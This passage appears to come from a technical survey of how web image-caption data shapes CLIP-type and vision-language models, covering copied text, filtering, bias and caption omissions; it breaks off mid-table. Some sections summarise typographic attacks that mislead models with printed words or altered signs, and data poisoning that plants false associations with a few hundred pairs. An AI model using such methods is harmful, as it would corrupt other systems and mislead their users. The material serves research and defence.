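In contrastive training, the most useful clue is whatever sets a pair apart from the rest of the batch. Several photos in a batch of 32,768 may show raincoats, but probably only one has "Harlow Autumn Catalogue" printed on it. The ratio r (how much more often an image and a text occur together than by chance) can therefore be enormous. Say this caption makes up one in ten million captions but comes with half of the images that have those words printed on them. Then r is

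0.5 / 0.0000001 = 5,000,000

compared with 1,000 for "yellow raincoat" in the earlier example.

Once a model can read the cover, it also learns less from the rest of the picture. If reading alone brings the probability of the right caption to 0.99, training pulls the image and caption together with a strength of only 0.01, and the model learns almost nothing more about raincoats from the pair.

### Copied words in LAION

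Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, ran a text-reading program on nearly 2 billion images from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. They found embedded text in 54.6% of them. For each pair they then calculated

copied share = (caption words that also appear in the image) / (words in the caption)

counting each different word once. If the catalogue's caption were "Harlow Autumn Catalogue 2019" and the year didn't appear on the cover, the copied share would be 75%.

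| | All images | Images with embedded text |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 1,985 million | 1,084 million |
| Caption copies at least one word | 33% | 61% |
| Average copied share, exact matches | 15.4% | 28.2% |
| Average copied share, fuzzy matches | 30.5% | 55.8% |

Fuzzy matching allows small spelling differences because the program misreads some words, but it also accepts different words that look alike, so the true share probably lies between the two figures. The introduction to the same work puts the share of captions with a copied word at over 90%, but the counts in its table give 33%.

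A word can appear in both an image and its caption without being the main link between them. In *T-MARS*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2023) therefore examined 500 LAION pairs by hand to judge what connected each image to its caption.

| What fits the caption | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| The picture (no embedded text) | 46.7% |
| The picture, but not the embedded text | 9.8% |
| Both the picture and the embedded text | 19.1% |
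| Only the embedded text | 20.7% |
| Neither | 3.7% |

Many of the pairs in the fourth row were book covers. With a sample of 500, the margin of error for that row is about 3.5 percentage points, but pairs of that row's type are clearly much more common in LAION than complete mismatches.

### Removing the text from the image

Lin and colleagues next measured how much embedded text contributes to CLIP scores. They painted over the text in LAION images, matching the surrounding pixels, and scored the results with the OpenAI model that LAION had used as its filter. Painting over part of an image can also damage the picture, so as a control they painted over the areas where a different image had text.

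| Image | Mean CLIP score |
|---|---|
| No embedded text | 0.322 |
| Embedded text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
| Random areas painted over instead | 0.326 |
| Only the copied words painted over | 0.299 |
| Random areas of similar size painted over instead | 0.334 |

The random patches account for about 0.010 of the 0.039 drop, so most of the drop comes from losing the text. Painting over only the copied words lowered the score almost as much as painting over all the text.

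The average image would still pass LAION's threshold of 0.28 with its text removed, so the pictures usually had some connection to their captions. Some pairs scored higher without the text, because a watermark, or the name "EMILY" printed on a bag, can lower the score of a picture that fits its caption well.

### Training with and without copied captions

To see what such pairs teach, Lin and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on different selections of 3 million LAION-2B pairs. These are the results with a ResNet-50 image encoder:

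| Training pairs | ImageNet | Average of 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 20.4% | 25.6% |
| No embedded text | 22.8% | 28.2% |
| Embedded text in every image | 7.1% | 16.4% |
| Embedded text in every image, no copied words | 19.3% | 24.7% |
| At least 30% of caption words copied | 3.1% | 13.7% |
| All caption words copied | 1.2% | 10.2% |

Embedded text did little harm when the captions didn't repeat it. The pattern was the same with 12 million pairs, where ImageNet accuracy was 36.0% for random pairs, 40.9% for pairs without embedded text and 12.9% for pairs with text in every image. The models trained on images containing text were the best at matching a picture of a printed word with the same word as text.

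These selections also differ in subject matter. Pairs with fully copied captions probably include many book covers and posters and few photos of animals, which would lower ImageNet accuracy even if the captions were ideal. Training on the same images with new captions that don't repeat the text would separate the effect of the captions from that of the subject matter.

Maini and colleagues came closer to this by making artificial pairs. They started with 180,000 ImageNet photos and their Flickr captions, added pairs of one kind at a time, and measured the change in accuracy per million pairs added. The change was +0.23 for ordinary pairs and +0.27 when the caption was printed across its own photo, so the extra text did no harm. Printing the caption across an unrelated picture gave −0.89, about as bad as pairing it with an unrelated picture that had no text printed on it (−0.80).

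The +0.27 seems to be evidence against the idea that reading displaces learning from the picture, although a model trained on a few hundred thousand pairs may not have learned to read well enough to match captions to images by their text. The experiment shows that, for a model meant to recognize objects, a pair whose image and caption share only text can be as harmful as a mislabeled one.

In another set of runs, which is directly relevant to filtering, Lin and colleagues grouped pairs by how far the CLIP score fell when they painted over the text in the image. They then trained a model on 3 million pairs from each group.

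| Fall in CLIP score without text | Mean CLIP score before | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 (the score rose) | 0.319 | 18.1% |
| 0 or more | 0.339 | 12.6% |
| 0.1 or more | 0.351 | 4.1% |
| 0.2 or more | 0.360 | 1.7% |
| 0.3 or more | 0.376 | 0.9% |

The groups with the highest CLIP scores produced the worst models. A stricter CLIP-score threshold would keep more of exactly these pairs.

### Masking the text before scoring

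T-MARS, the filter that Maini and colleagues built, scores each pair as if the image had no text:

1. A program finds the areas of the image that contain text. It doesn't have to read the text, which makes this step about ten times cheaper than matching words.
2. It fills those areas with the average color of the pixels around them.
3. A CLIP model scores the masked image against the original caption.
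4. The filter drops the half of the pairs with the lowest scores. Training uses the original, unmasked images of the rest.

The catalogue cover could pass this filter if the raincoat matches the caption well enough without the words, but a plain book cover would probably fail.

On the 500 hand-checked pairs, T-MARS removed 95 of the 103 in which only the text in the image matched the caption. It kept 46 of the 96 in which both the picture and the text matched, while a filter that drops any image whose text matches its caption kept 21. Masking text removes only one source of error from CLIP scores, so T-MARS also removed 76 of the 234 pairs with a matching picture and no text, which CLIP had scored low.

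The gains were large all the same. These are ResNet-50 results on a pool of 64 million LAION pairs, with the same amount of training each time:

| Pairs kept | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 26.3% | 23.9% |
| Top half by CLIP score | 25.7% | 23.4% |
| All except images whose text matches the caption | 29.1% | 25.8% |
| Top half by T-MARS | 32.5% | 25.0% |

On DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs, T-MARS reached 33.0% on ImageNet, compared with 27.3% for keeping the top 30% of pairs by CLIP score. Its average over 38 tasks was 36.1%, slightly above the 35.4% from combining Sieve and CLIP scores on the same pool. Maini and colleagues found that the gain on LAION data grew with pool size, but they tested pools of at most 128 million pairs, and datasets in use are many times larger.

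### Misleading labels

A model that has learned to match printed words with captions can mislabel an object when a different word appears beside it. If someone sticks a note with the word "taxi" beside a clock, the image's vector moves toward the vector for the text "taxi". In an invented example, the similarity to "clock" might fall from 0.27 to 0.24 while the similarity to "taxi" rises from 0.12 to 0.26, so the model answers "taxi".

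In *SCAM*, Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured how much written words mislead CLIP-type models. They used 1,162 photos of objects, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. A model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. As a control, the team covered the word with the note's own color. Across 99 models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points, and a digitally retyped version lowered it by 36. Larger notes lowered accuracy more.

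These tests also give evidence on whether CLIP-score filtering passes the problem from one model to the next. OpenAI's CLIP, which is easily misled, gives high scores to pairs with copied words. A new model trained on those pairs could then learn to rely on reading too, and serve as a filter in its turn. Westerhoff and colleagues compared models with the same design trained on different selections from a pool of 1.28 billion CommonPool pairs:

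| Pairs kept | Accuracy with the word visible |
|---|---|
| All | 88.7% |
| LAION's rule | 79.2% |
| Top 30% by CLIP score | 71.2% |
| Images similar to ImageNet's | 91.0% |
| DataComp's best selection | 80.1% |

With the word covered, all of these models were right at least 97% of the time. The CLIP-filtered model might be easier to mislead partly because it learned more of everything, including reading. The smallest DataComp models were hardly affected by the notes, presumably because they couldn't read them. General ability can't be the whole explanation, though, because DataComp's best selection gives higher ImageNet accuracy than CLIP-score filtering alone, and its model was harder to mislead.

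With a larger model and the full pool, CLIP-score filtering again lowered accuracy on the labeled photos, from 74.7% to 57.6%. LAION's rule barely changed it (74.9%).

But models can learn to read text in images without CLIP-score filtering. With the image encoder used in the table, OpenAI's CLIP scored only 39.7% on the labeled photos and MetaCLIP scored 58.7%, although both were trained on data selected by search terms, not CLIP scores. The same design scored 69% when trained on LAION-400M, which the OpenAI model helped filter, so another round of filtering doesn't always make models easier to mislead.

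Embedded text is common in web images even without filtering. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) found it in 50.3% of the 2 billion MetaCLIP images they used in *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, nearly the same share as in LAION-2B. Filtering may raise the rate at which captions copy this text more than it raises the share of images that contain text. The builders of CC-12M filtered with rules instead of CLIP scores. Among its images with text, Lin and colleagues found an average copied share of 15.9%, compared with 28.2% in LAION-2B. Some of that difference could come from CC-12M's other rules.

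### Labels and signs in vision-language models

Vision-language models make the same mistake, but the larger ones make it less often. Westerhoff and colleagues gave several of them the same choice between the object and the word:

| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
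| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Both LLaVA models use an image encoder from OpenAI's CLIP that scored 33.9% by itself. The larger one still got most answers right, so the encoder's output must contain enough information about the object for a good language model to use. Replacing LLaVA's encoder with one that was harder to mislead brought no clear improvement and made the model worse overall. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to the question didn't help either.

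Newer models can still be misled in harder tasks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SIGNPOST-Bench*, asked 20 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, to guess the coordinates of 5,111 street scenes and other photos. An image editor removed the signs in each photo or replaced them, in one version with a place name from another continent. Each guess earned a score of

100 × e^(−0.005 × error in km)

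so an exact answer scores 100 and an error of 138 km scores 50.

| Model | Original signs | Signs removed | False place name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 64.0 | 50.2 | 44.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.1 | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.3 | 32.0 | 25.9 |
| Average of 20 models | 47.1 | 37.7 | 29.9 |

The median error rose from 282 km with the original signs to 1,347 km with the false ones. When the false name could be found on a map, between 6.5% and 20.1% of a model's guesses fell within 50 km of that place. Guesses were closer to the falsely named place than in the version without signs in only about half of the scenes, so a limited number of very large jumps account for much of the average shift.

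A street sign deserves more trust than a sticky note on a clock because it is usually good evidence of where a photo was taken. All 20 models did better with the original signs than without them. The models also had to answer with coordinates alone, so they couldn't write out their reasoning about a conflict. In a smaller test with two older models, a prompt that warned of such conflicts raised the rate at which Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed them from 14.2% to 49.0%, but lowered it for GPT-4o mini from 32.8% to 19.3%. False statements in the prompt are a separate problem because that text isn't part of the image.

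### What a model loses if it can't read

In *Reading ≠ Seeing*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that 15 recent vision-language models read text in images almost perfectly but were poor at recognizing font styles. They attribute this gap to missing training data. That explanation fits web captions, since a caption that copies a book's title includes the words but almost never names the typeface.

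Removing all images with text has a clear drawback. Lin and colleagues pretrained BLIP, a model that can also answer questions, on 3 million image-caption pairs and then fine-tuned it for several tasks.

| Pretraining pairs | Questions about ordinary photos | Questions about embedded text | Finding images from captions that mention their text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 71.1% | 15.4% | 56.3% |
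| No embedded text | 71.2% | 13.7% | 31.8% |
| Embedded text in every image | 68.9% | 19.1% | 70.1% |

Leaving out images with text improved answers about ordinary photos by only 0.1 points and cut retrieval in the last column by 24.5. Too much copying also lowered accuracy. When text dominated the CLIP scores most strongly, accuracy on ordinary photos fell to 64.2%, and accuracy on embedded text was 18.4%, lower than in selections where text dominated less.

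Models can also learn to read without copied captions. Fan and colleagues trained image encoders on MetaCLIP images without captions, then attached each encoder to a language model and taught the combined model to answer questions. When the encoder was trained on all the images, the combined model scored 26.8% on questions about text and charts. Training the encoder only on images that contain text raised the score to 33.2%, and training it only on the 1.3% of images that show charts, tables or documents raised it to 40.4%. With a CLIP encoder of the same size, trained on all the images and their captions, the score was 36.1%. Dataset builders could therefore keep images that contain text to help models learn to read, even when the captions add little.

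The remaining difficulty is getting a model to read only when reading helps. Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Read or Ignore?* by asking models about the objects and the text in the same photo, with and without a misleading word added. Existing defenses made models harder to mislead about objects but worse at reading. The team instead fine-tuned a model on both kinds of question together, so that it learned to use the text when asked about text and ignore it when asked about objects.

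Instructions can also control whether an image encoder reads the text in an image. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image. Misleading printed labels reduced the baseline models' ImageNet accuracy to 48.3%, and the new encoder was less affected when instructed to ignore text. With a different instruction, it could represent the printed word instead of the object.

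## How regular patterns in captions become associations in models

A model trains on images and texts without being told which texts are true. Suppose speakers of some dialect call alpacas "llamas", while some sellers use the same word because they confuse the two animals. The dialect speakers' captions are correct and the sellers' are wrong, but both groups write the same word under the same photos, so a model would learn the same association from either set. Random mismatches don't teach such an association because they largely cancel out.

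Accurate captions can also teach a false association. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the example of land birds, which nearly always appear in photos with land behind them. The caption "a photo of a landbird" doesn't mention the background, but a model can match it to the background as easily as to the bird. By their definition, a model has this kind of bias if adding the background to the text changes almost nothing:

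p(image | "landbird") ≈ p(image | "landbird", land background)

The model then tends to label a water bird on land as a land bird. On a test that mixes birds and backgrounds, a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) averaged 88.6% accuracy, but only 27.6% on the hardest combination. Ye and colleagues could only infer where the bias came from because they didn't count birds and backgrounds in CLIP's training data, though researchers have now done this kind of counting for people.

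### Labeling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, labeled the people in the dataset's images so that they could compare its associations with those of models. Their copy, which they downloaded in September 2022, had 375.7 million pairs, 90.7% of the original. They worked in four steps:

1. YOLO11, an object detector, drew a box around every person it found. The team set a low confidence threshold so that it would miss few people, and got 276.8 million boxes.
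2. They dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels stopped agreeing well with human ones below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.
3. Three vision-language models labeled samples of the boxes, 3 million for gender and 7 million for race or ethnicity. The team kept examples on which all three models agreed, with a few exceptions for boxes that contained both men and women. They drew the race sample from images whose captions contained related words, such as the names of countries.
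4. They trained two classifiers on these examples and used them to label every box. Both classifiers could answer "unclear".

The labels describe how people look to others, which may differ from how they identify themselves.

One person checked the boxes in 200 images. The boxes were all correct in 82.5% of the images, 10% had a box around something other than a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box. Two people then labeled 648 images by hand. They and the classifier never confused men with women, but when a person was mostly hidden, the classifier sometimes guessed a gender from clothing where the labelers chose "unclear".

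Race was harder to judge. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky matches:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.638 between the classifier and the human judges, and 0.654 between the two judges. The classifier therefore agreed with the judges almost as well as they agreed with each other, but people often disagree about someone's race when judging from a photo.

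About 42% of the boxes showed men and 35% showed women. The classifier labeled 28% of people White, about four times the share it labeled Black, the next largest group. For more than half of the boxes, it found no clear sign of race or ethnicity.

### Which groups appear with crime words

Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for 63 crime-related words and compared each group's share of the matching images with its share of the whole dataset:

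relative change = (share of images with crime words) / (share of all images) − 1

| Group | Relative change |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People whom the classifier labeled Middle Eastern appeared with crime words about three times as often as their share of the dataset would predict. A news photo with the word "murder" in its caption may show a victim, a police officer or a politician rather than a criminal. A model can still learn to associate the word with the people pictured, because the caption applies to the whole image.

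The figure for Middle Eastern people may be somewhat too high. The classifier's training images had captions with words such as country names, and many of them are probably news photos. If the classifier learned to recognize the look of news photos as well as faces, it would label too many people in reports about violence as Middle Eastern.

The tone of captions also varied. Among captions that were not neutral, 33% of those for men were negative, compared with 21% for women. The share was highest for Middle Eastern people, at 40%.

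### Predicting a model's gender bias from its data

To see whether models pick up these patterns, the team compared gender imbalances in LAION-400M with those in models. They used lists of social categories, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,617 that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each category, they found the images that showed only women or only men and measured the dataset's bias as the percentage that showed women.

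For CLIP models, they compared the word's vector with the vectors of many images of women and men:

model bias = (average similarity to women − average similarity to men) / (standard deviation of all the similarities)

Stable Diffusion generated images for each category until 100 of them showed exactly one clearly male or female person, or until it had made 500 attempts. The model's bias was measured as the percentage of these single-person images that showed a woman.

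They then fitted a straight line that predicts the model's bias from the dataset's bias. R² measures the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for. With the larger list of categories, R² for a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M was between 0.57 and 0.71, depending on the test photos, and was highest on LAION's own images. Results for 12 CLIP models were similar. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63.

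These results are the basis for the claim that co-occurrence in the data predicts 60–70% of gender bias. The claim is easy to misread, because R² measures how well the line predicts differences between categories, and it doesn't measure how biased the model is overall. Take three invented categories:

| Category | Women in the dataset | Women in generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Sailor | 40% | 20% |
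| Client | 60% | 40% |
| Homeowner | 80% | 60% |

R² is 1 here because the points lie exactly on a straight line, yet the generator draws too few women for every category. The fit would be just as good if the model exaggerated every imbalance by the same factor. Training could therefore make the bias worse even when R² is high.

The remaining 30–40% of the variation has several possible sources. Girrbach and colleagues point to indirect links. If "wrench" often appears with "mechanic", and "mechanic" mostly appears with men, "wrench" may become associated with men even if few photos captioned "wrench" show anyone. They also fitted curves instead of straight lines, but this raised R² by only one to three points. Labeling mistakes must account for some of the gap, and the training method may matter too.

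The fit also doesn't prove that these captions caused the bias. Other web datasets probably have similar imbalances, so LAION-400M might predict the bias of a model that had never been trained on it. Stable Diffusion is close to such a case, since it was trained on parts of LAION-5B and processes prompts with a text encoder that OpenAI trained on other data. The results for race were inconclusive because too few categories appeared often enough with people who weren't White.

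A stronger test would change the associations in a dataset and train a new model on it. *FairDeDup* (2024) comes close by comparing CLIP-type models trained on LAION-400M with and without near-duplicates. Some biases became stronger and others weaker after the near-duplicates were removed, so changing the data changes the model's associations, but the direction is hard to predict. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets and also found that the choice of data predicts bias.

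An association may be difficult to correct later. According to *CLIP The Bias*, fine-tuning works well against a model's general preference for one group, but less well against links between a group and other concepts.

### Does a larger dataset dilute the bias?

Adding more data from the same web pages should barely change the associations, because the proportions would stay similar. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested this with CLIP models of the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en, which has a slightly higher share of hateful captions. They used standardized portraits of 597 people with neutral expressions and identical gray T-shirts. For each portrait, the models had to choose one of eight labels: "human being", four animal labels, "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person".

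The table gives the percentage of men that two of the models labeled "criminal":

| Model | Training set | Black | Latino | White | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (smaller) | LAION-400M | 99% | 98% | 89% | 89% |
| ViT-B/32 (smaller) | LAION-2B-en | 80% | 51% | 33% | 10% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION-400M | 12% | 2% | 8% | 0% |
| ViT-L/14 (larger) | LAION-2B-en | 77% | 71% | 61% | 29% |

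With more data, the smaller model used the label less often and the larger model used it much more often. The difference between Black and White men grew in both, from 10 to 46 points in the smaller model and from 4 to 16 in the larger one. In a third model, ViT-B/16, the difference shrank slightly.

The jump in the larger model is less dramatic than it looks because one accusatory label mostly replaced another. With more training data, the probability of "criminal" for Black men rose by 63 points, while the probability of "suspicious person" fell by 65. Birhane and colleagues warn that other labels or wording could reverse the results, and that the models also differed in batch size and length of training.

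Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Data Matters Most*, made the same comparison with different photos and labels. They measured the relative gap between groups, so if a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the gap is 50%. In their table, the gap grew with the larger dataset in 14 of 24 comparisons and shrank in 10, which is more mixed than their conclusion that the larger dataset makes bias worse on every measure.

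These models also applied crime labels to at most 8% of all faces with either dataset. At such low rates, a few faces can change the relative gap a lot. Both studies give good reason to doubt that more data alone will dilute a bias, but they don't show that more data reliably strengthens one.

### What people leave out of captions

Captions also mislead by omission, and the omissions are as regular as the errors. People seldom write what is obvious, what is absent or how many of something there are. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (Kamath, Hessel and colleagues, 2026) explains this with the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, which include saying no more than the situation calls for. Someone who posts a photo of a cat and a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog", because "a cat left of a dog" would suggest that the position matters. They are also unlikely to mention animals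 that aren't in the photo.

The team searched LAION-2B for four kinds of keywords, then read 100 matching captions for each kind to see how often the keywords described something visible.

| | Captions with a keyword | Estimated share that describe the image this way |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Time (before, after) | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Negation | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Spatial relations | 0.3% | 0.1% |

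*Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found negation words in 0.70% of LAION-400M captions. By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of captions. The negation words often had nothing to do with the picture. For example, the caption for a photo of ribs included "You will NOT fail with this technique".

Words like "before" are rare in captions, and Kamath and colleagues argue that they are also harder to learn from each example. Black shoes and a black horse share a color, but photos captioned "before a game" and "before an exam" may have nothing visible in common. Rarity alone can't explain why models struggle with these words, because even 0.1% of LAION-2B is about 2 million captions, and CLIP learns many objects from far fewer.

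When a web caption mentions an object, the object is usually in the picture, so a model can match most captions correctly while ignoring negating words such as "no".

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models understand negation by having them choose the right description of a photo from four. On one set of images, OpenAI's CLIP was correct 82% of the time when the right answer stated what was in the photo, but only 3% of the time when it stated what was missing, far below the 25% expected from guessing. For a photo of a dog, a model that ignores "not" will choose "This image does not include a dog" over "This image does not include a cat", because only the first names something in the picture.

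### Whether scale repairs omissions

Alhamoud and colleagues found that CLIP models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better. Kamath and colleagues ran a broader test on 32 CLIP models trained on 80 million to 2 billion LAION pairs. More computing power clearly helped with counting, but reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more. It helped only slightly with negation, and not at all with spatial relations or telling "before" from "after".

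They also tested vision-language models that write text. The table gives a selection, with accuracy in percent:

| | Spatial relations | Counting | Negation | Before or after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 30.6 | 43.4 | 11.5 | 58.5 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (much larger) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo, 7B | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
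| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |

The CLIP models may have had an advantage in counting because the test images came from LAION. Molmo did much better than LLaVA with about half as many parameters. Molmo's annotators had instructions to mention counts and positions when describing images, and its training data also included sets of questions about counting. This fits the idea that the content of the text matters more than size. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Developers of closed models such as o1 don't publish their training data, so it is impossible to tell whether their better scores came from scale or from more deliberate data collection.

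A CLIP model whose training data also included foreign captions translated into English scored 4 points higher on negation but lower on the other three tests. Its negation score was still well below chance. Speakers of other languages apparently leave much the same information out of their captions.

People do write this information down when asked. Kamath and colleagues had participants caption the same 100 photos under different instructions. With the instructions originally used for MS-COCO, 2 captions in 100 used negation and 2 described time. With instructions that asked for all four kinds of information, 52 used negation and 44 described time. Asking only for counts and positions increased mentions of those, but led to little or no increase in negation or time. When participants were only required to write longer captions, they wrote more of what people already tended to mention.

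Training on such text helps, though the gains so far are modest. LLaVA's counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4% after fine-tuning on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting, compared with 50.7% after fine-tuning on the same number of ordinary examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder on 229,000 pairs whose captions correctly stated what was absent. Its accuracy at choosing which of two image regions fits a negated description rose from 57.7% to 64.1%, where guessing would give 50%. The test photos came from the same collection as the training photos, so the gain might be smaller elsewhere. *Not Just What's There* (2026) warns that this kind of fine-tuning can overwrite other abilities and may not carry over to new kinds of images.

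*Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that CLIP-type models struggle with negation partly because of how they compare images with texts, not only because of their captions, since they still struggle after training on negated captions. Park and colleagues' results fit both explanations. Better captions helped while the training method stayed the same, but the model's score remained much closer to chance than to perfect.

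*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg et al., 2026) proposes a deeper cause, which is that images and texts contain different information, so the relations between concepts in a vision model don't match those in a language model at any scale. Two MS-COCO images had a cosine similarity of 0.96, but their captions had only 0.44, because one caption mentioned red double-decker buses and the other a spire at night. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues also found that a vision-language model can fail to recognize something that both its image encoder and its language model have learned, if it never appeared in the paired data used to join them. On this account, omissions from captions do harm because nothing else connects the picture to the word.

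### Details that an image can't show

Web captions also include names, dates and places that nobody could work out from the picture. Birhane and colleagues point out in their 2021 audit of LAION-400M that earlier image datasets had this problem too. ImageNet's curators recommended removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories for people, partly because many described things a photo can't show.

A captioner learns to include the kinds of detail that its training captions include, even when the image doesn't show them. Suppose the training data has 1,000 photos of beach weddings, each with a year in its caption. The years are spread evenly over a decade, and nothing in the photos reveals the date. The best possible captioner gives each year a probability of 10%. It still writes a year every time, because every training caption had one, and it is wrong nine times out of ten. If half of the captions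 had left out the year, it would write one about half the time. The captioner's probabilities correctly reflect the uncertainty, but a reader sees only a caption such as "Beach wedding, 2011", which states the year as if it were certain.

More data wouldn't help, because the date still wouldn't be in the picture. A contrastive model has less of a problem with such details, because the date doesn't help it match images with captions, so it gains little from associating the date with the image.

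A model can learn to recognize a celebrity's face, and a street scene often reveals its country, but most faces and rooms can't be identified from the image alone. Gideoni and colleagues used analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK" to test how much of this knowledge images contain. Text models ranked the right answer in the top ten more than 75% of the time, while vision models, using several photos of each concept, did so less than 45% of the time. The researchers think this is because some things, including countries and cities, are hard to capture in a picture. A captioner that names a country is therefore often relying on the words that usually accompany similar photos.

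When Google built Conceptual Captions, it replaced proper names with general words such as "actor", a precaution against training models on details that an image can't confirm. Experiments on the effect of such details are mostly indirect. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *HallE-Control*, concluded that vision-language models trained on detailed image descriptions invent objects when the descriptions contain finer detail than the image encoder can make out. That work concerns small objects, but the same reasoning applies to a name or a date, which no encoder could make out. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found a similar effect in a text-only language model, which made more mistakes about facts it had known before as it learned new ones.

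A direct test for web captions would be to train two captioning models on the same images, one with the original captions and one with names, dates and places removed, and count how many such details each model invents. The model trained on the edited captions would probably invent fewer, but it would also recognize fewer celebrities and landmarks.

### Planted pairs

Accidental errors are rarely perfectly consistent. Some sellers call an alpaca a llama, and others get it right. Someone who plants false pairs in a dataset can make the error completely consistent, and then very few pairs are enough to teach a model the false association.

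Carlini and Terzis (2022), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, taught a CLIP-type model a false association of their choice by planting 300 image-caption pairs in a dataset of 3 million, or 0.01%. Three pairs were enough to change the model's answer for one particular image. Image generators can be similarly vulnerable. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Nightshade*, needed fewer than 100 altered examples to corrupt what a version of Stable Diffusion drew for a chosen prompt.

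By contrast, when Chen, Wang and colleagues swapped 30% of captions at random, a share 3,000 times as large as 0.01%, their CLIP model kept about four-fifths of its accuracy. Random swaps slightly weaken everything the model learns, which lowers its average accuracy. But planted pairs change one association and can barely affect the average, so a standard benchmark might not reveal them.

A large dataset does little to prevent unwanted associations, because a model's answer about a subject depends mainly on the captions of similar images, whether there are a million other pairs or a billion.

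## What changes when captions are rewritten by a model

Rewriting keeps images that a filter would discard for their bad captions, and uses a captioning model to write new text for them. *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to build an image generator, reports that most image generators now train on such text. A rewritten caption usually describes its image better than alt-text does, but the captioning model makes mistakes of its own and can repeat them across millions of images.

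### From alt-text to a rewritten caption

The usual procedure has four steps:

1. A captioning model takes the image and writes a caption. Some versions also give it the alt-text as a hint.
2. A second model, often CLIP, scores how well the new caption fits the image.
3. A program drops new captions that score below a threshold.
4. The new caption replaces the alt-text, or the dataset keeps both and the training program picks one at random each time it uses the image.

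The Harlow photo has the alt-text "Harlow Women's Waterproof Jacket - Free Delivery". A captioner that sees only the picture might write "A woman in a yellow raincoat stands on a pier with a brown Labrador". If it also gets the alt-text as a hint, it might write "A woman in a yellow Harlow waterproof jacket stands on a pier with a brown Labrador".

| Detail | Alt-text | From the photo alone | With the hint |
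|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, pier, dog | Missing | Gained | Gained |
| Harlow, waterproof | Present | Lost | Kept |
| "Free Delivery" | Present | Dropped, rightly | Dropped, rightly |
| Breed of dog | Missing | A guess | A guess |

A model that rewrites captions can introduce new errors and repeat them across many images. If it calls most brown dogs Labradors, for example, it will mislabel many brown mongrels.

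BLIP (2022) was an early model trained partly on captions written by another model. The method used two copies of a web-trained model, each fine-tuned on the hand-written captions of MS-COCO. One copy, the captioner, wrote a new caption for each web image. The other, the filter, removed any new caption or original alt-text that it classified as not matching the image. A new model trained on the remaining texts produced better captions than one trained on the web text alone. However, because the captioner and filter started from the same model, the filter probably shared some of the captioner's mistakes.

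### Generated captions in DataComp

Nguyen, Gadre and colleagues (2023) tested rewriting on three of DataComp's pools in *Improving Multimodal Datasets with Image Captioning*. BLIP2, BLIP's successor, captioned every image without seeing the alt-text. One mix kept the alt-text for the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores and used generated captions for the other images if the new pairs met the same score cutoff. This recovered about half of the images that filtering on the alt-text alone would have discarded.

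The table gives the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP models trained on each selection:

| Captions | 12.8 million pairs | 128 million | 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
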